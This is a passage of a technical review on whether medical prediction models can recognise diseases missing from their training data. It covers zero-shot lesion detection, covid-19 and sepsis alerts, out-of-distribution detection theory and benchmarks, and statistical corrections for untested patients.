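The strongest recent evidence against the argument comes from *Diagnosis by Composition* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used 15,609 liver CT scans from one institution. Doctors usually take several scans of the liver in one session, before and after injecting a dye, because different growths take up and release the dye at different speeds. The data covered three common kinds of cancer and three common benign growths.

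The researchers trained their model to mark where in the scan each of 40 visible findings appears, such as "well-defined margin" or "low density", but not to recognise the six diseases themselves. Each disease is instead identified by a combination of two to five findings taken from published guidelines. For the most common cancer that starts in the liver, the findings are low density before the dye is given, brightness soon after, a fast fade, and a bright rim called a capsule.

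The model combines the findings by taking a weighted average of their scores at each point in the scan. Each score a has a weight proportional to exp(−10a), so the lowest score gets by far the most weight. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70 but the combined score is 0.10. One missing finding is therefore enough to rule out the disease at that point. This step has no adjustable parameters, so it needs no training cases.

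For each disease, Hou and colleagues removed every scan that showed it, trained a new model on the rest, and tested whether the model could detect the missing disease from its recipe. They compared this model with the same network trained on disease names, which takes the missing disease's name as text and looks for matching image regions.

| Disease left out of training | AUROC, trained on findings | AUROC, trained on disease names |
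|---|---|---|
| Hepatocellular carcinoma (liver cancer) | 0.834 | 0.691 |
| Intrahepatic cholangiocarcinoma (bile duct cancer) | 0.932 | 0.828 |
| Metastasis (cancer that has spread to the liver) | 0.846 | 0.765 |
| Hemangioma (benign growth of blood vessels) | 0.839 | 0.776 |
| Focal nodular hyperplasia (benign growth of liver cells) | 0.801 | 0.532 |
| Cyst | 0.809 | 0.689 |

The two approaches averaged 0.84 and 0.71 on diseases missing from the training data, but scored 0.931 and 0.916 when the training data included all six diseases. A test on familiar diseases alone would have shown almost no difference between them.

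The result is less clear for average precision, where the network trained on names did better for three of the six diseases. For focal nodular hyperplasia, the findings model's average precision was only 0.165, so most of the scans it ranked highly did not show the disease.

Hou and colleagues also tested their model on cases of two rare conditions from another institution, neither of which appeared in the training data. The AUROC was 0.890 for liver abscess and 0.829 for hepatoblastoma, a childhood liver cancer, compared with 0.830 and 0.662 for the best of the other models. The model identified each condition from a set of findings, including one that none of the six common diseases requires. It had learned those two findings from radiologists' reports on other lesions, so it had seen examples of every finding it needed without seeing a case of either disease.

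This experiment is a counterexample to the claim that a model can't detect what it never saw, but several conditions made it possible. Someone had already studied each disease and published its signs, which is not true of a new disease. The recipes describe textbook cases, and because the rule requires every finding, it will tend to miss unusual forms of a known disease. The patients had all had a detailed scan, while an early warning system has to work from routine data. The researchers also removed all scans of the missing disease from the training data, whereas undiagnosed cases stay in hospital records with the label "no". The experiment therefore doesn't test that kind of absence, which is the most harmful.

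The model also performed worse on scans from other hospitals. On 482 public scans covering four of the six diseases, its AUROC was 0.639 for diseases left out of training and only 0.743 for diseases included in it.

### Six findings without labels

CXR-LT 2026 ran a similar test on chest X-rays. The organisers withheld the labels for six findings: enlarged lymph nodes, bullae (large air pockets in the lung), goiter, infarction (tissue that has died for lack of blood), low bone density and scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). Teams could not train on labelled examples of these findings, but they could use text, as well as models that others had trained on X-rays paired with reports.

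The same team won both parts of the competition. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), by the organisers, reports an AUROC for this team of 0.926 on the 30 findings with labels and 0.807 on the six without labels. On those six, the second and third teams scored 0.671 and 0.590, and the other four teams listed scored between 0.50 and 0.53, close to guessing.

The winners used a model trained to match X-rays with the text of their reports, and gave it phrases describing each of the six findings. Radiologists often mention a curved spine or thin bones, so the model had probably been trained on descriptions of some of these findings, even though no label named them. The findings were therefore "unseen" in a weaker sense than in the liver study.

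The test was also easier than ordinary practice in one respect, because all 384 test images showed at least one of the six findings. Models had to tell a goiter from a curved spine, but they never had to pick out a goiter among healthy people. Teams with nearly random rankings had an average precision of about 0.17, and the winners reached 0.43. Both figures would be far lower in a general population, where these findings are much rarer.

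The scores for some findings are based on few cases. Of the 305 images from the main source, 245 showed scoliosis. The 79 from a second source included three infarctions and one case of low bone density. The overall score weights each finding equally, so a handful of images can change it considerably.

### Learning from descriptions instead of cases

In both studies, text compensated for missing cases. Large language models extend this approach because they learn mostly from text, including textbooks and published case reports. Such a model can suggest porphyria for a patient with unexplained abdominal pain even if the hospital has never recorded a case. A model trained only on that hospital's records has no data linking the pain to the disease.

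One experiment by Hou and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a written description can add. They took the network trained on disease names and, without retraining it, replaced the missing disease's name with a list of its findings. The AUROC rose for all six diseases, from an average of 0.71 to 0.79. But average precision fell for four of them, and the network, which had not learned to find each sign in the image, still did worse than the model trained on findings.

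A language model applied to patients' notes has a similar problem if the notes don't include the relevant signs. Its training text may have explained that a urine test identifies porphyria, but if nobody ordered the test and the notes mention only pain and nausea, it has the same information about the patient as any other model. Descriptions of diseases also tend to cover typical cases. If doctors have never recognised some form of a disease, it will be missing from textbooks as well as from patients' records.

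Giving a language model a written description of a rare disease doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, and its description fits 90% of the people who have it and 1% of everyone else. A model that flagged every patient who fit the description would be right about once in every 1,100 patients it flagged.

Tests on published case reports can make a model look better at recognizing conditions absent from its training data than it would be on a ward. Case reports are written after someone has made the diagnosis, and they usually include the symptoms and test results that turned out to matter. An undiagnosed patient's notes may lack those details. A fairer test would include every patient with similar symptoms, give the model only the notes written before anyone suspected the disease, and then run the reference test on a sample of those patients.

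### Covid-19 as a new disease

In early 2020, hospitals were using warning models trained before covid-19 existed. Researchers could therefore see what happened when a disease absent from the training data arrived.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model in four health systems, in the third week before and the third week after each system's first covid-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

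The drop in patient numbers can explain only part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts. If none of the patients who stayed away would have had an alert, and nothing else had changed, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the alerts as spurious and explain that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues, who did not measure the model's accuracy, are more cautious and note that the patients who remained in hospital were sicker on average.

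Many covid-19 patients were in real danger, so a sepsis alert could correctly signal danger but misidentify its cause. This matters because hospitals' procedures for sepsis alerts assume a bacterial infection, and antibiotics don't work against viruses.

Models that predict general deterioration rather than a specific disease performed better. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021) tested PICTURE, which they had trained on hospital stays from 2014 to 2018. It predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or a ventilator, or die, within 24 hours. They compared it with the Epic Deterioration Index, a similar model that many American hospitals use.

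| | Patients in 2019 | Patients with covid-19 in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays compared | 21,740 | 607 |
| Stays in which the patient deteriorated | 4.2% | 20.6% |
| PICTURE, AUROC | 0.819 | 0.849 |
| Epic Deterioration Index, AUROC | 0.763 | 0.803 |

Neither model became worse at ranking patients. The inputs that most influenced PICTURE's predictions for covid-19 patients were fast breathing, oxygen support, low oxygen levels and confusion, all of which the model could have learned about from other lung diseases. The researchers had also left most treatments, such as drugs, out of the inputs because patterns of care differ between diseases.

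The rise in AUROC doesn't show that covid-19 was easier to predict, because the two groups of patients differ in many ways. The covid-19 group was also small and came from one hospital. Deterioration was about five times as common in that group, so a threshold chosen on the 2019 patients would have produced a very different number of alerts.

*Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model* (2021) found an AUROC of 0.79 for the Epic deterioration index in 392 covid-19 admissions at a large academic hospital. At a high threshold, 74% of the flagged patients deteriorated, but the index flagged only 39% of all those who did. The new disease may not explain the missed cases, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* lists sensitivities of 24% to 50% for the index in other tests, at various thresholds, and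 the same combined AUROC of 0.79. The review treats the covid-only results with caution because restricting a test to patients with one disease can bias it.

These studies all tested how well models predicted which covid-19 patients would become dangerously ill. None of the models could identify which patients had covid-19, and a nurse who received a sepsis alert in April 2020 could not tell from it whether the patient had a bacterial infection, the new virus or neither. The models also had an advantage they would lack with many rare events, because severe covid-19 lowers a patient's oxygen level, which hospitals measure on nearly everyone. A silent seizure or a porphyria attack may leave the vital signs almost unchanged.

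## Unfamiliar patients: whether a model can tell that a case is new to it

The warning models that hospitals were using when covid-19 arrived could not identify the new disease. A model would still be useful if it could flag such patients as unlike anyone in its training data and leave the decision to a doctor. Computer scientists call this out-of-distribution detection. A detector gives each patient a novelty score, and if the score is above a chosen threshold, the model abstains from making a prediction.

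A model's prediction can be uncertain for a familiar case and confident for an unfamiliar one. If 1,000 training patients had identical values and half of them had the event, a prediction of 50% for the next such patient is uncertain, even though the patient is familiar. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describe a network that was trained on handwritten digits and then had to classify pictures of clothing. It made confident predictions for some of the clothes and uncertain ones for some ordinary digits.

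A patient can be unfamiliar to a model without being medically abnormal. A healthy 30-year-old would be unfamiliar to a model trained on intensive care patients. Very low blood pressure is abnormal, but it is familiar to the same model because it is common in its training data.

### Three methods applied to one patient

Suppose a hospital's model estimates the probability of a bacterial infection from six routine values. A woman arrives with a fever, and the staff want to know whether she resembles the patients the model was trained on.

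| Measurement | Average in training data | Standard deviation (typical spread) | Her value | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 37.2 | 0.8 | 38.8 | +2.0 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 90 | 20 | 120 | +1.5 |
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 20 | 5 | 25 | +1.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 125 | 20 | 115 | −0.5 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 | 2 | 95 | −0.5 |
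| White cell count (billion per litre) | 10 | 4 | 16 | +1.5 |

**Distance to the training data.** The simplest detector squares the six differences and adds them up, which gives 4 + 2.25 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 10. If the six values were independent and followed bell curves, about 12% of the training patients would have a higher total. A threshold of 12.6 would flag the most distant 5%, so the detector would not flag her.

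A better version, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which values tend to rise together. Suppose temperature and pulse have a correlation of 0.5. Together they contribute 6.25 to her total in the simple version but only 4.3 in the Mahalanobis version, because a fast pulse is expected with a fever. If her pulse were 60, they would contribute 12.3 in the Mahalanobis version, because a pulse of 60 and a temperature of 38.8 are each ordinary but rarely occur together. Another common version measures the distance to the most similar training patients instead of the average one.

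**Density estimate.** A density model estimates how common each combination of values is. If the model fits a single bell curve, the density at her values is about 1/150 of the density at the average. But suppose a tenth of the training patients had infections and formed a second cluster centred on her values. A more flexible model would then put the density there at roughly a tenth of the main peak, so she would look much more ordinary. One such model is a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to transform the training data into a bell curve. An autoencoder instead compresses each patient's values into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the originals. A large error suggests an unfamiliar patient.

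**Disagreement among several models.** The hospital trains five models on different random parts of the data and treats a wide spread in their estimates as a warning sign. For a patient unlike anyone in the data, each model has to extrapolate, and their estimates might be 15%, 40%, 62%, 80% and 93%. The five models estimate her risk at 86%, 87%, 88%, 89% and 90%, so this method doesn't flag her either.

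### A new disease with ordinary values

Now suppose the woman has a new virus that causes fever, a fast pulse and a raised white count. Another 199 patients with the virus arrive over the next few weeks, and their six values vary in the same way as those of patients with common infections. If the distance detector flags 8% of patients with common infections, it will also flag 8% of those with the virus, or 16 of the 200. The other 184 receive predictions like hers, about an 88% risk of bacterial infection. The five models agree closely because they all learned from the same kind of patient. Doctors who follow their predictions will prescribe antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

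Adjusting the threshold cannot help, because any threshold flags the same share of both groups. All three methods look for unusual inputs, but this disease produces ordinary ones. The hospital could still notice that the number of fever patients had doubled, but it would need another measurement, such as a virus test, to tell which patients had this disease.

Detecting unfamiliar patients also can't help with conditions that doctors never diagnose, such as silent seizures in patients with kidney failure. The training data already contain many such patients, so the next one will resemble them whether or not she is having a seizure.

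### What the theorems prove

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm that learns only from familiar cases can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector for every possible kind of unfamiliar case, however much data it has.

One obstacle is overlap, where some familiar and unfamiliar cases have the same inputs. Suppose 1,000 future patients have identical values. If 10 of them have a new disease, the best rule is to flag nobody, which gives 10 errors. If 900 have it, the best rule is to flag everybody, which gives 100 errors. The training data contain no cases of the new disease and are the same in both situations, so the algorithm has no way to choose between the rules. A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem of a new virus with ordinary symptoms by collecting more past records.

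Fang and colleagues show that detection can fail even when new and familiar cases don't overlap, because past records always leave gaps. If the training data include patients with temperatures of 38.1 and 38.2, a patient at 38.15 might be familiar or might have a new disease that happens to produce exactly that value. An algorithm needs some assumption about where new cases can lie before it can classify patients who fall in the gaps.

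The researchers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the algorithm can choose from a very wide range of rules. A hospital could make its inputs finite by sorting each of the six values into five bands, which gives 15,625 combinations, and flagging any combination it had never seen. This would work only if no new disease ever produced a familiar combination. Another condition, for familiar patients who come from a limited number of known populations, is that a single rule must be close to the best both for those patients and for every kind of unfamiliar case under consideration. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

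Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition. Under uniform learnability, an algorithm can state in advance how many records it needs for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, it must eventually reach that accuracy, but nobody can put a limit on the number of records beforehand. The weaker definition makes detection possible in several cases:

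| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar patients | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a number of records fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never have the same values | No | No |
| There is a gap of at least a known size between them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar patients' values lie within a known range |
| They never have the same values, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar patients' values lie within a known range |
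| They never have the same values, and the familiar patients are spread continuously over a region with no holes or dents | Yes | No |

The row with the gap has the simplest algorithm. If every new case differs from every familiar one by more than a certain distance, the hospital can accept anyone within that distance of a past patient and flag everyone else. This rule would never miss a new case, and its false alarms would become rarer as the hospital collected more records. The range condition is reasonable for patients, since measurements such as body temperature stay within limits.

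A patient with a rare but known condition would set off a false alarm until the hospital had a similar patient on file. The hospital also couldn't tell how long that would take unless it knew in advance the maximum number of records it might need.

The hospital can't check the assumption that a gap will separate diseases that don't exist yet from the ones in its data. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have helpful properties like this gap. That is plausible for a disease with a distinctive appearance, but a virus with the symptoms of a common infection leaves no gap.

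Their definition also gives the algorithm the proportion of unfamiliar cases in advance, so detection can count as learnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap. Learnable here means only that the algorithm approaches the best available rule. In the example with 900 new cases among 1,000 identical patients, the best rule still makes 100 errors.

### Tests on intensive care records

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested novelty detectors on two American databases, MIMIC-III, from a hospital in Boston, and eICU, from many hospitals. They trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, leaving out one group of patients each time. The groups were newborns, patients of one sex or ethnicity, elective or emergency admissions, and patients with kidney failure, epilepsy, thyroid disorders or high blood pressure with complications.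 They then checked whether the left-out patients received higher novelty scores than the others.

The team tried single neural networks, several ways of measuring disagreement among networks, and two density methods, one of them an autoencoder. Only newborns stood out, and no method reliably separated the other unfamiliar groups, although the density methods did better than the rest.

Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one input at a time by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a data error might. Most of the networks became more confident as the value grew. A simple model shows why. If every 10 extra heartbeats per minute multiply the odds of death by 1.5, a typing error that turns a pulse of 120 into 1,200 multiplies the odds by 1.5 another 108 times, and the predicted risk is practically 100%. Several models trained on the same data usually extrapolate in the same direction, so they may agree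 on the wrong answer.

Two other results show that unfamiliar patients and unreliable predictions are separate problems. When the researchers left out emergency admissions in MIMIC-III, the detectors did little better than guessing at flagging them, yet the AUROC for predicting death in that group was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.84 overall. Patients in the two databases were almost completely distinguishable, yet models trained on one predicted deaths in the other well, so abstaining for every patient from the other database would have withheld mostly good predictions.

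#### Advice on choosing a detector

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, advise hospitals to test a detector on the kinds of unfamiliar patients it might meet. These include people outside the model's intended age range, people excluded for now because of a treatment they are receiving, and people with a new disease. To imitate a new disease, a hospital can remove every patient with a particular known disease from the training data, train the detector on the rest, and measure how well it separates the removed patients from ordinary ones. The researchers recommend density methods and suggest that doctors review which inputs caused a high score.

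Tests on intensive care patients in Amsterdam were more encouraging than those of Ulmer and colleagues. A normalizing flow detected covid-19 patients with an AUROC above 0.90, and three other density methods scored above 0.70.

This is the best evidence in these studies that a detector can notice a new disease in routine data, but it has two weaknesses. First, the flow also scored above 0.90 for patients whom doctors only suspected of having covid-19, so it may have responded to severe breathing problems, or to differences in how staff collected the data, rather than to the virus. Second, the familiar patients were people about to leave intensive care, because the main model predicted whether patients would return or die after discharge. The same flow detected patients four or five days before discharge almost perfectly, and it scored 0.97 to 0.98 for patients on drugs that support blood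 pressure, so covid-19 patients may have stood out because they were sicker.

Removing a known disease from the data is also an easier test than a real outbreak, because doctors had already recognised the disease and its patients may have received distinctive treatment that shows in their records.

#### Does the finding still hold?

*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons on hospital records. It tested 7 density methods and 17 detectors that work on top of a trained prediction model, using a total of 73,006 patients from eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

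| Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Best AUROC of any method |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 1.00 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 |
| MIMIC-IV, heart and vascular unit | Other intensive care units | 0.80 |
| eICU, white patients | Other ethnic groups | 0.61 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.57 |
| eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 0.52 |

The near-perfect scores may have little to do with disease. The inputs included how many times staff had measured each value, so a detector could pick up differences in hospital routine. The researchers point out that the lowest scores may occur because the groups overlap, and a 68-year-old in intensive care does look much like a 72-year-old.

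The best method also changed from test to test. The normalizing flow came first on eICU in both the other-database and ethnicity tests, but scored 0.32 on the care unit test, worse than guessing. A hospital can't know in advance which method will suit the next new disease. A transformer, a newer type of neural network, was less prone to the false confidence that Ulmer and colleagues found, but was not much better at detecting similar patients.

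Later methods are better, but the basic difficulty remains. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) uses a type of network in which training changes only the parts that the training data reach. The method compares the trained network with an untrained copy, and if the two respond alike, the case is probably unfamiliar. It had the best overall average on seven benchmarks, three of them from eICU. But that average combines cases very unlike the training data with cases close to it, so a high figure doesn't show that the method can detect a disease that resembles a known one.

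Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, found that models that make predictions from tables of examples can confuse a familiar kind of case from a new source with a truly new kind of case. When they replaced test cases from known sources with cases from new ones, the AUROC of each of the eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points. In a dataset on gestures, the median confidence was 0.98 for familiar cases from known sources, 0.51 for familiar cases from new sources and 0.76 for a category missing from the examples. If hospitals differ as these sources do, an ordinary pneumonia patient from a new hospital could set off an alert while a patient with a new disease does not.

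To fix this, they leave out one group of sources at a time and score its cases against the rest. If ordinary patients from a left-out hospital typically have a distance of 14, a distance of 14 is no reason to flag a patient from the next new hospital. This method beat 16 others on 14 tables, with an AUROC 7.4 points above that of a carefully tuned nearest-neighbour detector. The work is aimed at web services such as online marketplaces, so the gain may differ for patient records.

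### Why images do better

Pathology slides, which show stained tissue under a microscope, contain far more information than six routine values. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for a model that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer. For each type, the detector combines one example slide with a written description, using a network already trained on slides and text. It flags any new slide that doesn't closely match either type.

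The detector's AUROC was 0.95 to 0.99 for cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas, even though these can look very similar to one of the lung cancers. It was 0.87 for rare lung cancers, where the best of the five strongest competing detectors reached 0.80. The detector relied on a biopsy from every patient, a special test that someone not suspected of having cancer wouldn't have had.

Detectors can fail on images too. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) includes a comparison of ten detectors on medical images. On unfamiliar cases close to the training data, nine had average AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.66. The tenth reached 0.92, but it also scored 0.99 on familiar cases whose appearance had changed, so it may respond more to how the image was made than to what it shows.

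In *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), a detector for telling unfamiliar three-dimensional scans from familiar ones had an AUROC of 0.85. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 68% of the other.

Ordinary photographs show a similar pattern. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), nine detectors scored 0.72 to 0.90 on unfamiliar categories similar to the training data and 0.85 to 0.99 on very different ones.

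### The cost of abstaining

Kahya and colleagues follow a common convention and set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar cases. The other 5% go to a person for review. In a hospital with 100,000 admitted patients, 100 of whom have a new disease, the detector would send 4,995 ordinary patients for review.

| Detector | New cases caught (of 100) | Ordinary patients referred for each new case caught |
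|---|---|---|
| No better than guessing, like the age tests on eICU | 5 | 999 |
| AUROC of 0.80, like the care unit test | About 33 | About 150 |
| As good as the slide detector on breast, colon and pancreatic cancers | 73 to 94 | 53 to 68 |

The middle row assumes that the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If only 10 patients had the new disease, the numbers in the last column would be ten times higher.

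A stricter threshold helps only if the detector is good. At a threshold that refers 0.5% of ordinary patients, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch about 53 of the 100 new cases and refer about nine ordinary patients for each new case caught. A detector that is no better than guessing would still refer 999 ordinary patients for each new case caught.

A few detected cases of a new disease could be enough to alert a hospital's doctors, but only if someone noticed what those patients had in common. That would be hard with a detector no better than guessing, because they would be five patients among 5,000 referrals, and their routine values would look like everyone else's.

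If a doctor reviews each flagged patient for ten minutes, 5,000 referrals take more than 800 hours. If the hospital instead withholds the prediction and continues care as usual, those patients lose the model's help, and they may be the ones who need it most. Zadorozhny and colleagues warn that when one outcome is rare in the training data, a density method can mistake new patients with that outcome for unfamiliar ones.

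Suppose the hospital's warning model would find 400 of the 500 patients who have a certain rare event, but the detector refers 100 of those 500 because few training patients resemble them. If the model would have found 80 of those 100, the hospital loses 80 correct alerts. If the detector is no better than guessing, it catches five cases of the new disease.

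## Corrections: what statistics can repair and what needs new tests

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same routine data. Doctors test 50 of them and find the event in 10. The true rate is 1% if none of the other 950 patients has the event and 96% if all of them do. The records don't exclude either extreme or any rate in between. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) makes the same point about untested patients in general, who could all have the disease or all be free of it.

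Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds. More records don't narrow them, because the uncertainty comes from missing test results rather than a small sample. If doctors tested a million patients in the same way, the limits would still be 1% and 96%.

An assumption can narrow the range of possible rates. Doctors tend to test the patients who worry them most, so a hospital might assume that untested patients are on average no riskier than tested ones. At most 20% of the 950 untested patients then have the event, and the true rate is between 1% and 20%. The hospital can't confirm this assumption from its records. It would be wrong if doctors mostly tested people who complain of pain and the event mostly happened to people too ill to complain.

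For a rare event, even the narrower range is too wide to be useful. If doctors at the hospital with 100,000 admissions test 2,000 patients and find 200 cases, the same assumption gives a range of 200 to 10,000 events, when the true number is 500.

Accuracy can also be bounded when some patients have no reference test. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, suggest counting all of these patients first as cases and then as non-cases, to see how far the results move. For Model A in the running example, sensitivity would be 5% if they were all counted as cases and 80% if they were all counted as non-cases.

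Each of the four corrections below replaces a range like these with a single figure, and each needs a stronger assumption to do so.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning treats recorded cases as real and everyone else as unknown rather than negative. The simplest version, which the computer scientists Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published in 2008, assumes that the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases. Every case then has the same probability, c, of being recorded, and the true risk is the recorded risk divided by c.

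In the higher-risk group of the running example, doctors record 120 of the 300 events among 10,000 patients, so c is 40%. Dividing the recorded risk of 1.2% by 0.4 gives the true risk of 3%. Case finding instead needs the risk among the 9,880 patients without a recorded diagnosis, 180 of whom have the event. If g is the recorded risk, the risk among these patients is g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g)), or 1.8%. Elkan and Noto's method enters each of them in the training data twice, as a case with weight 0.018 and as a non-case with weight 0.982.

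The records don't contain c, but *PULSNAR*, by Kumar, Davis and colleagues, estimates it by comparing the scores of recorded cases with those of everyone else. If recorded cases are a random sample of all cases, the hidden cases have the same spread of scores. Hidden cases can't outnumber unlabelled patients at any score, so the algorithm looks for the largest number of hidden cases that fits this limit.

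This works when some patients' data make the event almost certain, because nearly all the unlabelled patients with such data are then hidden cases. It can fail badly when the inputs are weak. In the running example, 60% of the recorded cases are in the higher-risk group, so 60% of the hidden ones should be too. That group has 9,880 unlabelled patients. If the method counted all of them as hidden cases, it would estimate about 16,500 hidden cases across the hospital, about 55 times the true number of 300.

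#### When detection varies

Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that every true case has the same chance of being recorded in health records, since doctors may miss mild cases more often than severe ones. *The Label Is Not the Disease* tested this with UK Biobank blood results. It ranked people with diabetes-range values by how likely they were to have a recorded diagnosis, given their other data. The share with a recorded diagnosis rose from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest.

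It is also hard to guess which groups doctors underdiagnose. Among people with anaemia-range values, 57% of non-white participants had anaemia on record, compared with 36% of white participants. The figure was 45% in the most deprived fifth and 34% in the least deprived. A correction that assumed lower detection in disadvantaged groups would have made the anaemia estimates worse.

If detection varies between patients, c must vary too. In the earlier example of leg clots, recorded risk was 0.8% in awake patients and 0.45% in sedated ones, and a single constant still ranks the awake patients higher. With the correct detection probabilities of 80% and 30%, the formula gives a hidden risk of 0.2% for awake patients and 1.1% for sedated ones, so the hospital would correctly scan the sedated patients. But the hospital can't get those probabilities from its records. A recorded risk of 0.45% fits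 a true risk of 1.5% with 30% detection, 0.5% with 90%, or 4.5% with 10% equally well.

PULSNAR tries to get around this by allowing detection to differ between types of case:

1. Train a model to distinguish recorded cases from unlabelled patients.
2. Sort the recorded cases into clusters, using the inputs that mattered most to the model.
3. For each cluster, train a separate model against all the unlabelled patients and estimate how many of them are hidden cases of that type.
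4. Add up the estimates.

PULSNAR assumes that recorded cases are a random sample within each type of case. Kumar and colleagues tested it on simulated data with five types. They labelled equal numbers of each type, but made the most common hidden type 16 times as numerous as the rarest. Hidden cases made up between 1% and 50% of the unlabelled data. PULSNAR's estimates of this share were close to the truth throughout, while three methods that assume every case is equally likely to be labelled gave poor estimates.

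The simulated data suited the method because every type had labelled cases. A type that doctors never record forms no cluster, so the method cannot estimate its hidden cases. One example is patients whose heparin reaction goes untested because their clinical score is low.

### Pseudo-labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens use the negative test results as well as the positive ones. Their method gives each untested patient an estimated label, called a pseudo-label, and improves the estimates in rounds:

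1. Train a risk model on the tested patients only.
2. Train a second model to predict each patient's chance of being tested.
3. Keep the real result for every tested patient, and give every untested patient the risk model's current estimate as a label.
4. Retrain the risk model on everyone, with an extra penalty for giving a high risk to an untested patient whom doctors would probably have tested.
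5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle.

The penalty reflects the idea that if such a patient had the event, doctors would probably have found it. Suppose two untested patients both have a pseudo-label of 40%, but the first had a 90% chance of being tested and the second had a 10% chance. The values that minimise the training error in the next round are about 30% for the first patient and about 39% for the second. Real results from similar tested patients stop the estimates from falling towards zero.

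In one simulated setting, a quarter of the patients had the event and a quarter were tested. One group had the event half as often as the other but was twice as likely to be tested. Across different true patterns of risk, the median AUROC was 0.657 when untested patients were counted as negative, 0.787 with pseudo-labels and 0.815 when the model was trained on tested patients alone. Pseudo-labels were more dependable than training on tested patients alone, with a worst AUROC of 0.768 rather than 0.623, and they left a smaller gap in accuracy between the groups.

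The researchers also used records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had a blood culture, so their sepsis labels were nearly complete. They hid some of the labels according to simulated testing rules, then tried to correct for the missing ones. Pseudo-labels gave a median AUROC of 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best competing method and 0.633 for a model with all the labels. The correction recovered most of the accuracy lost by hiding labels, but even a perfect correction would have produced a weak model.

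In both experiments, the simulated doctors chose whom to test using only data that the model could also see, but real doctors see more. In the earlier bedside example, doctors found 20 events among the 100 patients they tested, while the 900 others with identical data had only nine. Training on the tested patients gives the 900 a pseudo-label of 20%, which implies 180 events instead of nine. The penalty hardly helps, because it lowers the estimate for patients with a 10% chance of being tested only to 19.7% in the next round.

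Chang and Wiens measured how well the method ranks patients, not how accurate its predicted risks are. Neither experiment involved an event as rare as 1 in 200.

### A Bayesian model with medical facts built in

Balachandar and colleagues allow for doctors acting on information missing from the record. In their model, a patient's risk is the sum of a part that depends on recorded data and a part that doesn't, such as how much pain the patient is in. The chance of a test rises with the total risk, and other influences, such as a screening policy, can raise or lower it. Tested patients therefore tend to have higher unrecorded risk, and the model estimates how much higher.

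Many combinations of these quantities fit the same records, so the researchers add two medical facts. One is the disease's overall prevalence, taken from public health statistics. The other is that some traits affect testing only by changing a patient's risk. Height, for example, might slightly affect the risk of breast cancer, but among women with the same risk, it shouldn't affect who has a mammogram (a breast X-ray). A Bayesian method then calculates which values of the unknown quantities are plausible given the data and these facts.

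The team applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The team set the overall rate at 2%. Tested women account for 0.51 × 3%, or about 1.5 percentage points of that 2%. The remaining 0.5 points are spread over the other 49% of women, so setting the overall rate at 2% implies that their average risk is about 1%.

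Without the prevalence figure, the model estimated that breast cancer risk first rises with age and then falls, which contradicts what is known about the disease. Britain invites all women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years, but testing before 50 is unusual, so the younger women who were tested had a much higher risk than their untested peers. Adding the prevalence removed the false trend.

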